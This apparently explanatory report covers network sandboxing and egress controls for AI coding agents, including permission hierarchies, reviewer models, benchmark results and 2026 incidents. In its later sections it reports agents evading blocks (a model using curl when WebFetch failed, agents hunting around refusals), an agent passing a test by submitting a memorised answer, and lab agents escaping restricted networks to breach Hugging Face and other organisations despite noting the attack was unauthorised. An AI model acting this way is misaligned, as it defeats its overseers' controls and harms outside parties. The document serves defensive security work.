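| Party | Access it can add | Access it can remove | When another party disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | None by itself, but it can ask for a host or ask to run a command outside the sandbox | None | Whoever answers the request decides |
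| The repository's files | In Claude Code, domains and commands that run outside the sandbox | Anything a deny entry covers | If an administrator requires the sandbox, only the restrictions count |
| The developer | Domains, exceptions and single approvals | Any | The administrator's deny rules and locks prevail |
| An automatic reviewer | Whatever one request asks for | None, but it can refuse a request | In Codex, the developer can ask for one retry, which the reviewer may refuse again |
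| The administrator | Domains and exceptions for everyone | Any, including the developer's right to add domains | The administrator prevails, but stricter rules from others usually still count |

The model's row is accurate only if the agent can't edit the rules. According to Docker's *AI governance* (November 2026), Docker enforces them outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach them. Claude Code keeps some settings in the project directory, where the agent has to work. In October 2026, Anthropic documented that sandboxed commands can't write to the `.claude` settings files, the project's list of MCP servers or git's hooks. An allow entry can't override this protection, but turning off file isolation removes it.

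### When the administrator and the developer disagree

Administrators set managed settings, which users and repositories can't override. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (June 2026) describes Codex's equivalent, a file called `requirements.toml`. If a developer chooses a forbidden value, such as running without a sandbox, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the developer.

An administrator's choice to turn on the sandbox in Claude Code overrides the developer's choice, but Claude Code combines the domain lists from both. If an administrator permits three domains, developers can still add others unless the administrator also locks the list.

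| Product and date | Domains that developers add | Restrictions that developers add | How the administrator prevents additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Join the managed list | Count | `allowManagedDomainsOnly` |
| Codex, June 2026 | Join the managed list | Presumably count, since deny rules win | `managed_allowed_domains_only` |
| GitHub Copilot, July 2026 | Join the organisation's list, if a repository administrator adds them | Can't delete the organisation's entries | A switch that turns off custom rules for repositories |
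| Docker with an organisation policy, November 2026 | Don't count | Count | No extra step |

Copilot's defaults give individual projects the most control. In July 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn the firewall off completely unless the organisation's owner had locked that setting for every repository.

In June, Docker's *Organization policy* stated that a company's policy replaced all local rules, so a developer couldn't block a destination that the company allowed. By November, Docker's *Organization policies* stated that deny rules from developers and kits still applied under a company's policy. The change helps developers with unusually sensitive code, who can now add a restriction without asking anyone.

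A policy also has to reach the developer's machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* (August 2026) ranks the sources of policy, with settings from Anthropic's servers first, then device management, then a file on the machine. By default, Claude Code uses the first source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others. Suppose the shop's company keeps its domain list in a file, and a colleague later sets a default model through the web console. Claude Code then stops using that list without warning, although its `/status` command names the skipped file. Turning on `allowManagedDomainsOnly` avoids this, because Claude Code reads that setting from every source administrators control and combines their domain lists. Codex uses lower-ranked sources to fill in any settings that higher ones leave unset.

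Codex and Docker also handle an unavailable policy differently. If Codex can't download a company's cloud requirements and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. Docker refuses requests once its saved policy expires. Codex's approach lets developers keep working through an outage, but it makes sense only if running without the policy is less harmful than stopping the agent. A company that would rather stop the agent can put the same requirements in the system file on each machine, which needs no download.

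None of these controls fully stops a determined developer. Someone with administrator rights on a laptop can edit Claude Code's managed file, and another company's agent on the same laptop doesn't read that file. Docker's *Organization governance* (November 2026) warns that developers could avoid the rules by signing in with a personal account, and recommends allowing only members of the organisation to sign in on managed machines.

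### Settings that arrive with the repository

A repository's files often come from people the developer has never met. Even in a company's own project, a colleague's pull request or the agent itself can change them. If these files could loosen the sandbox, the people whose code it is meant to contain could give that code more access.

Letting projects carry some permissions can save work. The shop's maintainers know that it needs registry.npmjs.org, and if they put this in a shared settings file, new colleagues don't have to find it out for themselves. Claude Code applies a shared settings file's allow rules only after the developer trusts the workspace. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* states that Codex loads a project's configuration only when the developer trusts the project. But developers may trust a project because they want to work on it, without reading its settings.

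In 2026, two Claude Code releases limited how a repository's settings could loosen the sandbox. Where an administrator required the sandbox, version 2.1.282 began ignoring a repository's list of commands to run outside it, and version 2.1.285 began ignoring every repository setting that loosened it. Version 2.1.285 also stopped projects from turning unsandboxed retries back on after developers without an administrator had turned them off in their own settings.

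Anthropic calls this state "admin-required". An administrator creates it by turning off unsandboxed retries in managed settings, but also has to turn on the sandbox. A developer without an administrator can get the same protection by turning off retries with the `--settings` option when starting Claude Code. Turning them off in the ordinary user settings stops retries, but the project's other settings that loosen restrictions still apply.

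The repository's deny entries still apply, so a project can make a required sandbox stricter. The administrator or the developer has to add any exceptions the project needs. The developer's own list of excluded commands still applies, and Claude Code has no lock that restricts that list to managed settings. The design therefore protects a company against a stranger's repository much better than against its own staff.

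When a developer answers a network prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves the approval for that project. Under an admin-required sandbox, it saves the approval in the user's settings instead, which has the side effect of opening the host in every project. Choosing plain "Yes" limits the approval to the current session.

### Three answers to an unlisted host

If the shop's tests try to contact an unlisted host, the product can ask the developer for approval, send the request to a reviewing model or block it.

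The developer knows the task best. If the agent requests access to the rounding library's documentation, the developer can quickly recognise the site and approve it. This works while approval requests are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that when requests are frequent, users turn the sandbox off, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules so broad that the requests stop. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox.

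Anthropic's evidence on approval fatigue is that permission prompts fell by 84% after it introduced sandboxing. It attributes the figure only to "internal usage" and doesn't give the number of users, the period or the mix of tasks. Some fall was certain because sandboxed commands can run without a prompt, so the figure mainly indicates how much ordinary work can be done inside the sandbox. It doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which is what would improve safety.

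With Auto-review, Codex can send approval requests to a separate agent instead of the user. That agent reads the proposed action, the user's messages and the relevant tool results, then approves or refuses. OpenAI's *Auto-review* (May 2026) calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

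Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. The developer was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, consistent with the reported reduction of roughly 200-fold.

| Test of Auto-review | Cases | Result |
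|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | Requests that users had approved, from internal work in March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
| Prompt injection | Synthetic attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| Prompt injection, all categories | The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% refused |
| Overeager actions | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security or irreversible changes | 90.3% refused |

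The approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but the users it agrees with may have been approving prompts without reading them. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a safety test, so the other results come partly from invented cases. The reviewer let through about one in ten overeager actions. It also missed cases in the broader injection test, though the researchers consider many of those too minor to refuse. In the researchers' red-teaming, both people and programs found ways to mislead the reviewer. Connections to permitted hosts need no approval, so the reviewer doesn't check them.

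Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier in a similar way. Since version 2.1.271, the agent has attached to each sandboxed command a list of the hosts it needs, such as `pypi.org` and `*.pythonhosted.org` for a Python install. The classifier reviews the list together with the command, and approval allows access to those hosts only until the command finishes, so approvals don't accumulate over a session the way a developer's answers can. Anthropic's sandbox documentation gives no figures for how well the classifier judges hosts.

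Refusing any host that isn't on the allowlist is the most predictable option, and persuasive text in a web page can't change the result. It suits work that runs overnight with nobody to ask, and work on code so valuable that one bad approval would do serious harm. Claude Code's strict allowlist and its managed domain lock also stop the agent from adding hosts to a command. However, a legitimate download from an unlisted host fails until someone edits the list.

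A reviewing model is a reasonable choice for long tasks where a mistaken approval would do limited damage. It works better with a good allowlist, because fewer requests reach it. OpenAI advises adding narrow permissions for common safe work before relying on the reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly.

### Exceptions that remove the boundary

Approving a host leaves the rest of the sandbox in place. Claude Code also has exceptions that let a command run with no file limits and no network proxy.

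| Exception | When it applies | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded command | The whole command line matches the `excludedCommands` list | Delete the entry |
| Unsandboxed retry | A command fails in the sandbox and the agent asks to run it again outside | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` |
| Start without a sandbox | A required component is missing or the platform is unsupported | Set `failIfUnavailable` to `true` |

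Developers can exclude a command from the sandbox if the tool can't work inside it, but an exclusion may allow more than they intended. Excluding `git push` to make an SSH connection work lets that command reach any host. Excluding a script that the agent can edit is even riskier. If a tool only needs one more host or directory, allowing access to it keeps the command in the sandbox.

Who approves a retry outside the sandbox depends on the permission mode. In October 2026, a retry needed the developer's approval in Manual mode and the classifier's in auto mode, and it ran without approval in `bypassPermissions` mode. An allow rule such as `Bash(curl *)` also approves the retry, so a developer who wrote it to avoid routine prompts may have unknowingly let curl run outside the sandbox. Anthropic offers a rule that forces a prompt for every Bash retry in any mode.

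Turning off retries doesn't help if the sandbox never started, so a company that depends on the sandbox needs all three settings: sandbox on, retries off and `failIfUnavailable` on. This is called failing closed. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so with these settings the program exits at startup on native Windows machines. The company can either apply the requirement only to its macOS and Linux machines or move Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

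Codex has a full-access mode without a sandbox or approvals. An administrator can block it by permitting only the read-only and workspace-write modes. OpenAI (May 2026) suggests full access inside a container where Codex's own sandbox can't run, assuming the container provides the isolation. The developer then has to set the container's network rules, because Codex no longer enforces any.

### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

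OpenAI's published example from May 2026 combines several of these choices. The files that hold the settings also determine who can change them.

| Setting | File | Can a developer loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two sandboxed modes | `requirements.toml` | No |
| Cached web search only | `requirements.toml` | No |
| pastebin.com blocked | `requirements.toml` | No |
| login.microsoftonline.com and `*.openai.com` allowed | `requirements.toml` | Apparently, by adding domains, since the example doesn't make the list exclusive |
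| Auto-review answers requests | `config.toml` | The developer can choose manual approval, unless a requirement fixes the reviewer |
| Some GitHub and Kubernetes commands run outside the sandbox | `default.rules` | Probably, by adding rules, unless a requirement is stricter |

Under this configuration, the shop's agent could edit code and run tests without asking. The npm registry isn't on the list, so the agent's first `npm install` would need approval, which Auto-review would probably give. An upload to pastebin.com would fail. A company that copies the example should also check that commands have network access, since the domain requirements don't turn it on.

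OpenAI allows two kinds of command to run outside the sandbox: those that list and view pull requests, and those that inspect a Kubernetes cluster. It permits them because engineers use them daily and they only read data. But the domain list doesn't apply to them, and their output goes to the model. The safeguard is a cluster account that can't read secrets or customer data.

OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks this setup has stopped or how often developers extend the list. The example is useful mainly for showing how to divide the work, with fixed limits covering a few serious risks and a reviewer handling unfamiliar requests.

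### What connection logs add

A log of the proxy's decisions shows whether the rules fit the work. In March 2026, Docker recorded each host, the rule that matched and the number of requests. If the log shows 40 refused requests to the same documentation site, the administrator can add that site instead of opening the whole web. The administrator can also consider removing hosts that no task has used for months.

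Denials deserve particular attention because they leave little trace elsewhere. Docker argues in its announcement of audit logs that a record of allowed actions shows only that agents are active, while denials show whether the controls have any effect. A low number of denials can still mean either that the agents behaved well or that the policy permits too much. Docker's records also distinguish a missing allow rule from an expired policy, so an administrator doesn't add a host when the problem is policy delivery.

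Codex can log the user's request, the approval decision and the tool result along with the proxy's decision. OpenAI's security team uses these logs to find out why an agent did something that triggered an alert. A second AI system reads them first and passes its analysis to people, who separate normal behaviour and honest mistakes from real incidents. Codex ignores log-routing settings in a project's files, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, so a repository can't redirect the logs.

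Detailed logs create a privacy problem. OpenAI's internal example records the text of user prompts, which may contain private code or personal data, but OpenAI advises other companies to leave this setting off unless their policy explicitly permits it.

The logs cover only traffic that passes through the point of enforcement. A leak through an allowed host appears as an ordinary permitted connection. Commands that run outside the sandbox don't appear in the proxy's log, so a company that permits them also needs records from the machine or the office network. Docker's *Audit logs* cover sandboxes on developers' machines but not those in Docker's cloud, which have a separate log.

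## What tests and incidents show about restricted networks

A company that restricts its agents' connections can judge the result by three measures, which people often confuse:

- **Blocking:** whether a forbidden connection fails.
- **Compliance:** whether the agent accepts the refusal instead of looking for a way around it.
- **Completion:** whether the agent still finishes its task.

Suppose a test in the shop's project needs a file from an unlisted host. If the proxy refuses the connection, the block has worked. The agent complies if it reports the problem or finds the same file on a permitted host, but not if it looks for a fault in the proxy. In either case, it may succeed or fail at repairing the checkout page.

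A good result on one measure is weak evidence for the others. An agent that never tries a forbidden connection looks perfectly compliant, but you can't tell from its log whether the proxy would have blocked one. The near-final version of Claude Opus 5 that used curl when WebFetch failed did badly on compliance, whether or not it completed its task.

### Task completion with 205 permitted domains

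The most detailed evidence is about task completion. In August 2026, *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues) tested 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software, configuring a web server and training a small model. OpenAI's three models ran in Codex, Anthropic's four in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four in a harness called Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in total.

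| Policy | Account | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator (root) | Writable | Open |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | No added limits | Open |
| Strictest | Ordinary user who can't gain further rights | Read-only outside the workspace and some temporary and cache directories | 205 permitted domains |

The researchers adapted the 205 domains from the default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions and also permitted the addresses each agent needed to reach its model. A proxy answered requests for other domains with a 403, and a firewall rejected connections that didn't use the proxy. Private addresses and the metadata endpoint were always blocked. The researchers added no domains to help with particular tasks. The benchmark's own solutions to 36 tasks used the network, and only nine of the 30 domains they needed were on the list.

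Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required writing to read-only directories, and one needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The table gives success rates on the remaining 82 tasks.

| Model | Control | Non-root | Strictest | Change in cost, control to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 77.2% | 79.3% | +24% |
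| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 78.0% | 79.3% | +68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% | +11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2% | 69.9% | 67.5% | +24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8% | 72.8% | 70.7% | +36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.2% | 63.4% | 60.2% | +8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 68.7% | +21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 64.2% | 58.9% | +20% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1% | 64.6% | 58.9% | +20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | 61.0% | 57.3% | +9% |
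| MiniMax M3 | 58.9% | 50.4% | 48.0% | +5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 55.7% | 48.8% | 43.9% | +25% |
| All 12 | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% | |

Every model did worse under the strictest policy than in the control runs, with losses ranging from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5. With only three runs per task, small differences between models mean little. The results also depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate across all 89 tasks fell by about half when it ran in Grok Build instead of Codex, even without restrictions.

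The design doesn't isolate the effect of the network rule, because the strictest policy adds the domain list, the read-only files and further limits on privileges to the non-root policy all at once. Still, the averages suggest that the domain list reduced success only slightly on this benchmark. Success fell by 5.6 points when the agents lost administrator rights but the network was still open, and by another 1.8 points when the other restrictions were added.

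The benchmark's own solutions show more clearly where the network mattered. Of the 82 solvable tasks, 50 had a solution that still worked under the strictest policy, and the researchers had to write new solutions for the other 32. According to their list, the network rule alone broke six of the original solutions, file or privilege limits alone broke 15, and a combination broke 11.

The agents' success rate fell mainly on those 32 tasks, from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change the researchers couldn't distinguish from noise. Before restricting an agent, a team can do a similar check by running the project's usual build and test scripts under the policy. If the scripts work, the agent probably will too.

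Another reason the loss was small is that the list is permissive. For all but one of the tasks that needed an unlisted domain, the researchers found an equivalent file or package on a permitted host. Two of their solutions downloaded data from Amazon's storage service, which the list permits through the wildcard `*.amazonaws.com`. A company that removes this entry gains some protection against exfiltration but should expect more failed tasks than this study found.

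Restrictions also make successful work more expensive. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy. Under that policy, the success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, while the median cost roughly tripled on both. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code when the normal installation failed.

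Completion scores can also be wrong. In 13 runs, an agent passed the task that needed the Hugging Face file by submitting the exact expected number, which was all the benchmark checked. In one run the researchers describe, the proxy had refused the download and the agent had never processed the data. The model may have memorised the answer from its training data, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. A developer whose agent reports success after a blocked download should check where the result came from.

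### What agents did after a refusal

*Permission Denied* provides much less evidence about compliance. The term "policy-graded" in its subtitle refers to the three levels of restriction. The researchers didn't grade violations or score the agents' compliance. They also didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so an agent learned of a rule only when a command failed.

The researchers had complete records for 2,051 runs under the strictest policy, and about a third of these runs included at least one blocked action.

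| Restriction | Runs with a blocked action | Blocked actions | Average in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The researchers estimate that 62% of the blocked connections went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Package managers often retry failed downloads automatically, and the records don't show which repeated attempts were automatic and which were an agent's decision to try again.

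Trying another source isn't necessarily a violation. In one task, most agents failed to download a statistics package from its usual servers, then found it in a permitted Ubuntu repository. A company that allows the Ubuntu repository would probably be happy with that. But if the company had blocked the package itself for security reasons, the same behaviour would defeat the purpose of the block. The company couldn't specify this difference with a domain list.

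The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% in the control runs to 2.7% under the strictest policy. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Persistence is useful when a permitted alternative exists, but otherwise it wastes time and money. The benchmark's plain 403 response may have contributed to this persistence, since it doesn't explain the policy. A message that names the refused host, as in Claude Code's sandbox, might help an agent decide when to stop.

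Telling an agent its limits may also affect whether it complies. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a 500-scenario benchmark of how often agents took harmless but unrequested actions. When the researchers removed the statement of what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The benchmark didn't test refused connections, but the result suggests that a company should state its network rules in the agent's instructions as well as enforce them.

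### Designers' tests and outside tests

Developers usually test their own sandboxes, and they mostly test whether forbidden connections are blocked. These tests can catch mistakes, but developers tend to check only for the failures they thought of.

Tracekit Box, the virtual machine without a network card, is a clear example. Ghosh reports that it passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on 26 October 2026. Four of them concerned the network:

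- The virtual machine had no network interface except loopback.
- A request to an unlisted site waited for a person's approval and failed when nobody answered.
- An install from the Python registry succeeded.
- The proxy refused a request to the metadata endpoint.

In two further checks, the proxy inserted a secret for its intended host and blocked the secret's placeholder when it appeared in the wrong part of a request. Each check covered only one representative case.

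Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and found nine faults, six of them in the egress proxy. The most serious arose because the proxy did not verify that the host it had checked was the one that received the request. A real credential could have gone to a different host while the log named the correct one. The proxy now refuses such requests, and Ghosh also fixed the other eight faults.

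These are good results for a first version, but they don't cover compliance. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and instructed it to escape. The paper also doesn't measure how much the system slows work down.

*Permission Denied* is more independent in one respect, because its authors work for Accomplish AI, which made none of the 12 models. But they designed and tested the restrictions themselves. Before each run, they checked that permitted operations worked and forbidden ones failed, including some deliberate attempts to bypass the rules, and they discarded any run in which a required check failed. Companies could sensibly copy this routine. The researchers state that they measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how effective they were as security. The results also don't test the sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code, because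 the benchmark used its own proxy and firewall to impose the limits.

Outside testers sometimes find that an agent system has no egress policy. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that both proprietary agent systems they tested in 2025 allowed outbound connections. They recommend limiting these connections to authorised endpoints.

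Research on egress control for agents is scarce. Rashidi's July 2026 survey sorts 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments into 17 categories, and the category for network egress control contains one paper. That paper is about filtering the messages an agent receives from other agents and limiting the detail in the messages it sends them. It doesn't test which hosts a coding agent should be able to reach.

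The true number of relevant studies is probably higher. Rashidi warns that the search may be incomplete, and its listed terms include "sandbox" and "access control" but not "network" or "egress". The survey also puts each paper in only one category. For example, one paper filed under isolation controls browser agents through their web requests, while another, filed elsewhere, tests for unwanted network access. Rashidi found no paper that compared isolation systems with access-control systems on a shared benchmark, so a company can't look up which kind of product blocks the most attacks for a given reduction in completed work.

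### Laboratory agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during training or evaluation. The most serious case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) had limited the test environment's network access to installing packages through an internal registry cache. The cache itself had internet access, and OpenAI wrongly assumed that agents could use it only to install packages.

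According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found that they had used accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products.

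OpenAI stopped the active evaluation runs, notified Hugging Face and reported the flaw in the cache software to its vendor. It also quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs, and began creating more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on internet access.

Both the network block and the agents' compliance failed in this incident. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. OpenAI found that it didn't improve the evaluation score. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Developers should let agents report a task as blocked and stop, so that they have less reason to keep looking for a way out of the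 restricted network.

In late May, well before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they rebuilt the cache and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's security monitoring led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

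Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, covering only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

In OpenAI's smaller case on 20 September, a research agent reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Ghosh notes that the sandbox's network filter had a gap because it didn't cover name lookups. Ghosh's system avoids this gap by making all lookups on the host, and it looks up an unlisted name only after someone has approved the connection.

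On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The tests apparently relied on the mistaken assumption that the test environments kept the models away from real systems. A malicious package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

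### How far the incidents apply to commercial sandboxes

These cases show that capable agents can find weaknesses that a restricted network's operators overlooked, and can continue after recognising that they lack permission. They don't measure how often an agent in Codex or Claude Code would do the same during ordinary work.

OpenAI's July evaluation differed from the shop repair in almost every relevant way. OpenAI told the models to find and exploit security flaws, reduced their tendency to refuse such work, and turned off the classifiers it uses in its products. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning on problems that might have had no solution. A request to fix a rounding error creates much less pressure to break out.

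The case is still relevant despite these differences, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that coding agents use, also took part, although with reduced refusals. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company made this assessment itself after the event, and safeguards that detect an attack may not prevent it.

The mistaken assumption about the package cache applies most directly to companies. An internal mirror usually has its own internet connection, so if the agent's sandbox can reach only the mirror, the mirror becomes part of the boundary. The company should limit the mirror's connections to the registries it copies from, prevent agents from changing what it stores, and install security updates promptly. Ghosh similarly warns that any permitted service that fetches material for its users may pass their data on.

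The September failure is less likely in products that control name lookups, as Claude Code's sandbox and Docker's do, according to their vendors. A company with valuable code should still test lookups in its own setup. Commercial users can also misconfigure a sandbox, as happened in Anthropic's case. They could catch many such mistakes by testing a few connections that should work and a few that should be blocked before each important job.

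In May 2026, the Zero Day Initiative invited researchers to attack three commercial products, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, at its Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest. Entries had to cross a security boundary during normal use, and attacks that depended on unsafe modes didn't count. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three products, although several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about. The contest confirms that outsiders can find serious faults in these products, but it didn't test their egress policies.

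Rashidi also confirmed a Claude Code flaw that let a malicious repository take data off the machine, including Anthropic API keys, before the developer had decided whether to trust the repository. Claude Code was meant to wait for that decision. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65, so developers with older versions need to update even if their allowlist is sound.
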